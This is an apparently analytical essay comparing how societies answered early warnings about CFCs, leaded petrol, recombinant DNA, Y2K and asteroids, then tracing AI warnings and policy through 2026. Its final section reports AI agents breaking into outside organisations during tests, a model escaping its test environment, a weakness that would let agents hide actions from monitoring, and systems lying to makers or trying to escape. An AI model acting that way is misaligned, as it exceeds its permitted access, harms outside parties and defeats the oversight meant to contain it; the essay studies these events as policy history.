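In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, warned of "a very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid-19 appeared about three months later, too soon to tell whether governments would have acted on such an extreme warning.

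The US government committed far more money to relief after Covid-19 arrived than to preparing for the next pandemic. The US Government Accountability Office puts federal Covid-19 relief at about $4.6 trillion, most of it for households, businesses and state governments. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion, about 1.4% as much, over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic. Congress never funded the full plan, but in December 2022 it passed a far less expensive law that reorganised preparedness work and created a permanent White House office to oversee it.

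International funding fell short by a similar margin. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that the world needed to spend $31.1 billion a year on pandemic preparedness, including $10.5 billion a year of new international money. That money is especially hard to raise because states can free ride on each other's contributions. The Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, was set up that year to help fill the gap. Its first two rounds of grants totaled $885 million, about 8% of the $10.5 billion needed for a single year.

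By 2025, political support for pandemic preparedness had largely faded in the United States. In August the health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the kind that had arrived fastest in 2020. The department said it would move the money to other vaccine technologies it considered safer. That May, WHO members had adopted a pandemic agreement but left the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines to a later annex. The United States took no part, and its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026.

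The WHO estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years. If harm on that scale produced a burst of relief spending but only modest spending on preparing for the next pandemic, a lack of severe warnings can't be the only obstacle to preparedness. Governments did learn that they can develop a vaccine in under a year, which supporters of waiting could reasonably cite as a reason to prepare less, but a vaccine doesn't help people who fall ill before it is ready.

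## Histories of technological warnings

A case history can trace how people responded to a danger from the first credible warning, whereas budget records usually start with a disaster. Five dangers are worth comparing because they seemed so different in severity, likelihood and nearness when people first warned about them.

| Danger | First credible warning | What people feared | Visible event | Rules or money | Cost of precautions |
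|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 | Slow loss of ozone and more skin cancer | Antarctic ozone hole, reported in 1985 | American spray-can ban in 1978, treaty in 1987 | Low for spray cans, higher for other uses |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | Slow poisoning of the public | Deaths of factory workers in 1924 | Phase-out from the 1970s | Lower profits from the alternative |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | Escaped bacteria carrying dangerous genes | None | Research pause in 1974, rules in 1976 | Delay and safer laboratories |
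| Y2K bug | Early 1970s | Computer failures on a known date | Minor failures in 2000 | Mostly 1996 to 1999 | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Asteroids | 1980 | A very rare impact that could kill over a billion people | Comet hits Jupiter in 1994 | Survey goal in 1998 | A few million dollars a year for the search |

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they were cheap, didn't burn and hardly reacted with anything. That stability also lets CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

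That September, Rowland and Molina forecast that if CFC production grew by 10% a year until 1990 and then levelled off, the world would lose 5% to 7% of its ozone by 1995 and 30% to 50% by 2050. The forecast was severe, but most of the predicted harm was decades away and nobody had measured any loss yet.

Americans responded to the warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer by buying fewer spray cans. Oregon passed a ban on CFC spray cans in 1975, and the federal government banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Sweden, Norway and Canada followed. Manufacturers could switch to pumps, roll-ons or hydrocarbon propellants, which cost less than CFCs. The European Community did less. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* describes the Community's 1979 policy as a voluntary agreement to limit production. In 1980 its members agreed to cut CFC use in spray cans by 30% from the 1976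 level, but most of that cut had already happened. They also capped production capacity at a level well above what their factories were making.

The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC production stayed constant. Its estimate rose from about 7% in 1976 to 16% in 1979, then fell to 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984.

Government action didn't rise and fall with these estimates. The United States adopted its ban before the estimates peaked in 1979. In 1980, when the estimates were still high, the EPA proposed limits on other uses of CFCs, but the Reagan administration let the proposal lapse. In March 1985, when the estimates were near their lowest, 20 nations signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts.

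Two months later, Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that more than a third of the ozone over their station was disappearing each spring. No model had predicted this. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required wealthy countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

The Open University points out that countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol before anyone had evidence linking the ozone hole to CFCs, and without any definitive example of harm to people or ecosystems. Some of the negotiators, including Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, say the hole played little part. The hole surely increased public interest, but scientists did not announce the main evidence that chlorine had caused it until about two weeks after the signing.

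DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, changed its position more slowly. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It also looked for substitutes but stopped most of this work around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and nobody had a reason to pay more for a replacement. In 1986 it supported international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years. Some historians think it expected to do well in a market that regulation would create.

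On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFC emissions. On 15 March, a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to end production in wealthy countries by 2000, and they later changed the deadline to 1996.

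The economics of the Montreal Protocol were unusually favourable for the United States. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer far into the future. If the United States had made the cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. It was therefore like the large state in the coordination models, which gains by paying even if no other state does. The treaty's trade restrictions then gave other countries a reason to join.

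The cheap American ban came four years after the 1974 warning and the treaty came after 13, so how quickly the world responded depends on which response one counts. IGSD's *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* describes "an immediate global response" to the warning, while Mégie (2006) stresses that the issue emerged in the early 1970s and international rules didn't come until the mid-1980s.

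The delay mattered because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In 2001 the European Environment Agency still expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following 50 years. But the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs from 1987 would avoid 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, the chemist who invented CFCs, had earlier found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Needleman and Gee describe in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* how warnings about leaded petrol began before most drivers had used it.

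In 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from a new gasoline additive would probably collect on busy roads and seriously threaten public health. The Surgeon General asked General Motors about the danger. Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". General Motors then paid the government's Bureau of Mines to run animal experiments. The terms let Ethyl, the company that made the additive, comment on and approve drafts.

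In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died within days of each other, and another 35 had severe symptoms. At least six more had died at other sites. Newspapers ran headlines about men going mad, and New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines published a report that found no risk to the public. Several leading doctors criticised it because the experiments had used too few animals for too short a time.

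At a public conference in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson called lead as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease. The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined about 250 garage workers and drivers over a few months and saw no good reason for a ban. It recommended further studies, but the government didn't fund them. For several decades almost all the research came from the industry or from scientists it paid. (This is also an example of how firms can gain by controlling what anyone knows about their products.)

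This history suggests that an extreme warning is not enough. Henderson's warning was extreme, public and early, and about a dozen deaths accompanied it. But the dead were factory workers who had handled concentrated lead, so companies could argue that the remedy was to handle it more carefully. Henderson was worried about small doses over many years, which would not cause such visible deaths.

The cost to society doesn't fully explain the failure either. Needleman and Gee report that an alcohol additive was equally effective and that experts judged it cleaner. But alcohol was likely to be much less profitable for the companies making the choice, General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil, which had close financial links.

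The removal of lead from petrol began when keeping it became expensive. American car makers adopted catalytic converters in the 1970s to meet limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins the platinum in them. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the EPA also ordered cuts on health grounds, because it feared that somebody would invent a converter that tolerated lead. The industry challenged these rules all the way to the Supreme Court and lost. By then independent scientists had also shown that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their ancestors had before the industrial revolution. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, writes that it took two years to put lead into petrol and 60 to remove it.

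In *Which Future?*, Nielsen groups leaded petrol with asbestos, DDT and CFCs as inventions whose early critics "got little traction". This is true of leaded petrol and asbestos but misleading about CFCs. Companies had been selling CFCs for about 40 years before anyone credibly warned that they could destroy ozone, and sales of spray cans began falling soon after that warning.

### The recombinant-DNA pause

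In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread, so he postponed the experiment. In 1973 scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. They acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research,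 issued rules based on these ideas.

This case is the clearest counterexample to the claim that societies wait for extreme warnings before acting. The warning was cautious, nobody had been harmed, and action came about a year after the first formal request.

But the pause required little sacrifice. It delayed a few experiments in a small number of laboratories for about seven months, before any company had a product to defend. Free riding was also difficult because researchers knew each other, journals could refuse their papers, and the NIH could withdraw their grants. The warning was unusually credible because several of the people giving it were asking to restrict their own work, much as the volunteers in the communication experiments burned money to be believed.

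The pause also gave scientists time to run tests. In 1979 NIH scientists reported that the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, when carried inside bacteria, was far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH had already begun relaxing its rules and continued to do so. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. The danger seems to have been much smaller than some had feared, but a false alarm is easier to forgive when it delays research for only seven months and people then check whether they were right.

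Asilomar is weaker evidence about dangers that involve armies or large industries. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and most participants had similar training and interests. The same request would have been much harder to enforce on companies competing to sell a drug.

### Y2K repairs

To save memory, early programmers often stored years as two digits, so a computer might read the year 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about this in the early 1970s, but few organisations acted for the next two decades. The delay was partly reasonable, because memory was expensive and many programmers expected others to replace their software long before 2000. The US Social Security Administration, which had to calculate payments years ahead, began repairs in 1989.

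Most of the spending to fix the Y2K computer bug came after 1995, as the warnings became more alarming. The economist Ed Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70%. The US Commerce Department later estimated that Americans had spent about $100 billion on the problem, and forecasts of the worldwide cost ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion.

Very little went wrong when the date changed to 2000. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, where a computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Supporters of the repairs say the small number of failures shows that the repairs worked. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that small firms and countries such as Italy and Russia had done much less and also had few problems. Quiggin thinks many organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. The comparison isn't perfect,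 since Italy and Russia depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that American suppliers had already made, but it does suggest that much of the spending was unnecessary.

Y2K is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Societies spent heavily before any serious harm, but they did so late and after some extreme warnings. The danger also lacked most of the features that make protection hard to fund. It had a fixed date, so nobody could put off the work indefinitely. A bank could search its own code for the fault instead of trusting an expert. A bank that repaired its payroll system also kept most of the benefit, though it still depended on electricity and telephone companies to fix their own systems.

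### Asteroid surveys

In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. Astronomers then began to estimate how often smaller but still catastrophic objects hit the Earth. An asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits roughly once every 500,000 years, and estimates from the early 1990s suggested that one near the dangerous end of this size range could kill about 1.5 billion people, mainly by ruining harvests. That averages 3,000 deaths a year, although almost every year has none.

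Congress asked NASA in 1990 to study how to find asteroids that could hit Earth, and in 1992 a group of scientists proposed a survey using six new telescopes. Congress didn't pay for the telescopes, which would have cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, or $300 million over the survey's 25 years.

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark scars, some as large as the Earth. Because astronomers had predicted the impacts more than a year ahead, much of the world was watching. That week a committee of the House of Representatives voted to ask NASA for a plan to catalogue dangerous asteroids within ten years.

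As Katrina did in California, the comet made an existing danger easier to picture, but it was slow to affect budgets. In the mid-1990s, NASA was still spending only one or two million dollars a year on the search. It formally adopted the goal of finding 90% of the kilometre-sized objects in May 1998, and spending rose to about $3 million a year. By then, there had also been a brief scare about an asteroid that might come close in 2028, and the first of two Hollywood films about impacts was in cinemas.

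NASA was still spending only $4 million on its asteroid search in 2009, although Congress had told it in 2005 to find objects as small as 140 metres. By 2014 it was spending $40 million. A much smaller asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people, but this can explain only part of the increase. The budget had already reached about $20 million before the explosion, partly because the Obama administration wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid.

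By 2011 astronomers had found about 90% of the kilometre-sized asteroids near the Earth, and none was on course to hit it within the next century. The search cost well under $100 million, partly because the surveys could use better detectors and telescopes that the Air Force had already built. Hanson could fairly cite the savings as a benefit of waiting, but nobody could have known in 1992 that no large asteroid would hit within 20 years.

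Societies will sometimes pay to look for a danger of very low probability, as they did with asteroids. But asteroid warnings were already extreme in severity, and the search cost very little by government standards. The task was also well defined, no industry stood to lose from the results, and a group of astronomers had requested the work for years. A government looking for hazards in commercial products has few of these advantages.

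### The European Environment Agency's false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected 14 case histories, including radiation, asbestos, CFCs and overfishing. It dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898; Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The preface argues that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information, since governments often ignored "loud and late" warnings as well as early ones.

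Every case in the first volume was a danger that turned out to be real. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but found none suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* says they left Y2K for possible later study. The agency acknowledged that most contributors had taken part in the events they described. Farman, for instance, wrote the chapter on the ozone hole he had helped discover.

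In a second volume, published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap. Their paper, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They agreed with the critics on only four: the 1976 American swine flu vaccinations, warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the planting of extra corn in 1971 as a precaution against a plant disease.

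| Verdict | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Precaution would have created or did create another risk | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are far rarer than ignored warnings. Their figures can't support this, partly because they counted a warning as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and later evidence showed with high confidence that the feared risk was absent. That is a sensible test of whether regulators overreact, but it excludes false warnings that regulators rightly ignored. For example, the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism doesn't count as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine.

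Of the 32 cases the review classed as either real or false, four were false, or one in eight. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false as well would raise the share to 15 out of 43, or 35%. That is too high, because one of the 11 was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. But the share of false alarms does depend heavily on whether one is judging warnings or regulations. Another 32 cases are unsettled, and they could also change the share a great deal.

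Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed an earlier version of Hansen and Tickner's review but objected that it used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as "real". Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. A more basic problem is that the review drew its 88 cases from critics' complaints. Nobody knows how many warnings there were in total, so the review can't show what share of warnings prove false.

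The swine flu case did the most harm to people of the four. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain that resembled the 1918 one, and one died. Within two months President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. Health officials stopped the programme in December after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then they had received 107 reports of the disease, including six deaths.

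The government had moved quickly on a severe but uncertain warning. One of its advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was clearer evidence of a pandemic, but others thought it would then take too long to distribute. Either choice was defensible at the time, and Hansen and Tickner say the same of the programme itself. After officials had promised to vaccinate everyone, however, they had little room to change course.

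### Which warnings people remember

Case histories of disasters make societies look worse at responding to warnings than they are. Suppose a society receives 100 warnings, of which 20 are correct. Unable to tell the correct warnings from the false ones, it acts on half of each kind, so it averts ten disasters and suffers ten. A historian who studies only the ten disasters that happened will find an ignored warning before every one. She will miss the ten correct warnings that society acted on and the 40 false ones it was right to ignore.

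A historian might find 50 cases in which a society spent money on precautions and no disaster followed. If the precautions prevented a disaster in ten of these cases and there was nothing to prevent in the other 40, the ten successes would look like false alarms unless someone investigated them carefully.

Hansen and Tickner's list of 88 alleged false alarms includes the destruction of the ozone layer, which a book had dismissed in 1994, seven years after the Montreal Protocol. People recognise the Protocol as a success today mainly because scientists could measure the chlorine in the air and calculate what would have happened without the treaty. No such measurement exists for the laboratory accidents that Asilomar may have prevented.

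The five cases here are all famous, so they can show that moderate warnings sometimes succeed and extreme ones sometimes fail, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers would ideally list every serious warning from a particular period before looking at what happened next. They would then record how severe and likely each danger seemed at the time, what it would cost to avoid, and whether anyone acted.

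### Sleepwalk bias

The researcher Stefan Schubert described a related error in 2016. He thinks people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them. He calls this "sleepwalk bias", because the forecasters imagine society sleepwalking into a catastrophe it can see coming. His examples include Karl Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, predictions that the world would run out of resources, and predictions about Y2K.

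The 1974 ozone forecast assumed that CFC production would grow by 10% a year until 1990, but production fell within a year, partly because of the forecast. Rowland and Molina weren't wrong, since they had said what would happen if production kept growing. Their figures didn't account for the response to the warning, so they were not a prediction of the actual ozone layer in 2050.

Schubert's examples have their own selection problem. Looking only at predicted disasters that never came will make people seem good at avoiding disasters, just as looking only at disasters that happened makes them seem bad at it. Some of the predictions may also have failed because the danger was always small. His argument is also compatible with a high funding bar, since people who work hard once a danger is obvious may have done little until then, as roughly happened with Y2K.

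Relying on Schubert's correction also invites free riding, because people who expect others to respond in time have less reason to do so themselves.

In 1925, Henderson predicted that lead poisoning from leaded petrol would develop so gradually that the fuel would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. By the mid-1970s, American cars were putting about 200,000 tonnes of lead into the air every year, and European cars were emitting about the same amount.

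## Warnings about AI, 2023 to 2026

The story of AI is unfinished, unlike those of CFCs and leaded petrol. One of the best-known early warnings was already about as severe as a warning can be. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were building some of the most capable AI systems.

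The sentence gave no probability or date, but some company leaders have since been more specific. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four.

The American government's response sped up in the second half of 2026, after AI systems had broken into other people's computers. If an extreme warning were enough, the response should have been strongest soon after 2023.

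| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Warning |
| July 2023 | AI companies make safety promises to the White House | Voluntary measure |
| November 2023 | Britain launches a public institute to test AI | Money |
| January 2026 | California's law on the most capable AI takes effect | Binding law |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its agent broke into Hugging Face | Incident |
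| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a pause in some of its training | Voluntary measure |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei calls for a slower pace | Warning |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI pauses training again | Voluntary measure |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary measure |
| 28 October 2026 | British budget adds money for AI security | Money |
| Early December 2026 | Three bills on the most capable AI are before Congress | Proposed law |

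### Agents outside their tests

An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks without a person directing each step. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test of hacking ability, an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that its own models had breached three outside organisations during tests. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website for health statistics during training, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

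OpenAI began a wider review of its agents' behaviour. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The known harm was limited, but the companies had meant to contain these systems and failed.

### Pauses and promises

In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped its test environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during this pause the company set teams of agents to break out of its research systems,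 and that they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it dealt with these flaws before it resumed training on 1 October.

Unlike the biologists of 1974, OpenAI paused work that its business depends on, though only for 3% of a year. OpenAI also received much of the benefit of the pause, because a company whose agents escape can expect lawsuits and lost customers. In that respect, the pause was more like a bank's Y2K repairs than a contribution to a public good.

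A company that paused for a long time would lose a great deal, and would do little to protect everyone else if its rivals carried on. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, which it could do alone, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. The other two measures require rivals to agree, and those rivals face the same problem as the ten states in the coordination models.

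President Trump made a series of policy changes later that month. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that they followed the resignation of a little-known Anthropic engineer who had warned about the dangers of AI. Giving up a job may make a warning more convincing, but this resignation came in the same weeks as the news about rogue agents, so nobody can say how much difference it made.

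On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The first deadlines followed in December, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes:

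- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls.
- Also by 31 January, it should aim to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying.

The auditors may therefore be in place a month before the standards are. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies. Still, each of the six companies now knows that its rivals have made the same promises with the same deadlines, which makes it a little easier to keep its own.

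Governments and companies around the world took the fastest precaution of the autumn without needing an accord. On 22 October, they shut down websites after AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. AFP reports that they were racing to protect themselves from hackers. Each owner faced a specific danger that might arrive within hours. Each also got most of the benefit of its own precaution, so there was no reason to expect free riding to delay action.

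### Laws and bills

American states had begun to pass binding rules before the Hugging Face breach. Tam's *United States* summarises the main ones. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's narrower rules rely on internal reporting and whistleblower protection. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also places duties on companies that make the most capable models.

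California and New York passed AI laws in 2025, so legislatures can act on AI without waiting for a disaster. These laws mostly require companies to look for dangers and report what they find. They are better evidence that societies will make companies look for and assess risks than that societies will accept expensive limits on the technology itself.

Congress has passed nothing comparable, though members have drafted bills. In June, before the summer's disclosures, a House committee advanced a bill to give the government's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with fines of up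 to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

But the bill's proposed powers might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill's definition of an incident leaves out anything that happens during structured testing, and that it covers only systems offered to other people.

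Later proposals are stronger. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws. By 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

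That bill had one Republican backer, and although Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trump can veto what they pass. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. That is a reasonable time to build a regulator if the worst dangers are decades away, but if AI advances as quickly as many AI companies expect, the rules could come too late for the systems that prompted them.

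### Who pays for the checking

The American testing centre gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. It has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director. In April one director was hired and fired within days, and the next lasted a few months.

By comparison, a $5 billion federal programme pays for scientists to use AI in fields from biotechnology to nuclear energy (Riddle, 2026, *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*). Even if the government spread the $5 billion over ten years, it would spend 50 times as much each year on this programme as on the testing centre.

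Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $200 billion on capital projects in 2024, at least 20,000 times the centre's annual budget. Much of that money went to data centres, though not all of it was for advanced AI.

Charities pay for some of the checking that governments don't. Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of AI safety, expected to spend about $40 million on a single call for technical research. In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, received about $17 million through a group of donors called the Audacious Project. These are individual grants, not total spending in either field, but each was larger than the American centre's yearly budget.

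These ratios don't prove that safety work gets too few resources. A crash-test laboratory doesn't need as large a budget as a car factory. Whether testers can do their job matters more than the ratios. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents behave in the real world, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. Private evaluators also depend on AI companies, which can limit their access or stop using them.

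When outside reviewers do get access, their findings suggest that the work is worth paying for. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

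Britain responded to the year's incidents with new funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the budget also provided £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. A government probably would not have created that unit a year earlier.

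techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts more than £415 million for AI security, but only part of this appears to be for checking AI. It lists £120 million for the institute. The other money it lists is for defences against biological and cyber threats, and much of that will pay for new uses of AI. techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked for more money for the institute itself.

Britain had also started early. In April 2023, about five weeks before the extinction statement, the government promised £100 million for a taskforce that later became the institute. The taskforce was partly meant to help Britain adopt AI, which may have made the money easier to find.

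### What voters say

Public concern rose well before the incidents. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI went from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, then stayed near that level, at 50% in 2025. ChatGPT became popular at about the same time as the extinction warnings, so the surveys don't show how much each contributed to the rise.

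By November 2026, AI was influencing votes. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that 56% of respondents in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice of candidate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll on the same question. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

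These results are weaker evidence of fear of catastrophe than they seem, because the question combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose over electricity bills, water use or noise. A voter who blocks a data centre may slow AI a little without having thought about extinction. Hashim and colleagues mention a more direct poll, in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown.

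### Eight conditions for a warning shot

Many people who expect societies to ignore warnings about AI still hope that a limited disaster would change that. In August 2026, researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence (AI more capable than all humans) proposed eight conditions that such a disaster must meet to prompt an effective response. They applied these to possible events such as an AI-caused pandemic, but not to that summer's breaches. The breaches meet some of the conditions but not others, and most of these verdicts are matters of judgement.

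| Condition | What it requires | The summer's breaches | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens | Met | Fact |
| Timely | There is still time to prevent something worse | Unknown | Judgement about future AI |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Weak | Judgement |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Partly met | Judgement |
| Unexpected | It surprises those who need to change their minds | Probably met | Judgement |
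| Attributed to AI | People see AI as the cause | Met | The companies' own disclosures |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Mixed | Judgement |
| Response ready | A worked-out policy has well-placed supporters | Partly met | Bills and drafts |

Attribution was unusually easy because the companies themselves reported what their agents had done. It would be much harder after a pandemic. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might look no different from any other. In July a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. That is easier to picture than a breach of a software platform, but by August nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved. The events that frighten people therefore aren't always the ones that can be traced to AI.

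The breaches were only partly sudden, because the disclosures came over several months and people had time to get used to them. Specialists had predicted for years that capable systems might get out of their tests, but many politicians probably hadn't expected it so soon.

The list also makes success look less likely than it may be. If each of the eight conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, an event would meet all of them only about 6% of the time. But the conditions often occur together, and neither the Montreal Protocol nor the 1974 research pause needed all eight. The conditions are better treated as things that help than as requirements.

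### Explained away, or used to speed up

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a clear warning shot will come. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they recall that people used to say the world would take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. By August 2025, systems had done both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". People could say that it happened rarely, or only in contrived experiments. They expect that when systems try a little harder next time, people will already consider it old news.

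They add that the gap between a limited failure and a catastrophe may be large. An AI partway to superintelligence wouldn't do a proportionate share of the damage, so the early signs may all look minor. Any disaster small enough to survive would probably come from a fairly weak system, and companies could then argue for building a better one.

In response, a leading company stopped training twice in 2026, Britain paid for a new unit and members of Congress wrote bills. But Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, after which NASA's engineers could work out the probable cause and redesign the spacecraft. OpenAI's repairs are useful because they made it harder for agents to get out, but they don't explain why the agents tried to leave, so Yudkowsky and Soares's objection still stands on that point.

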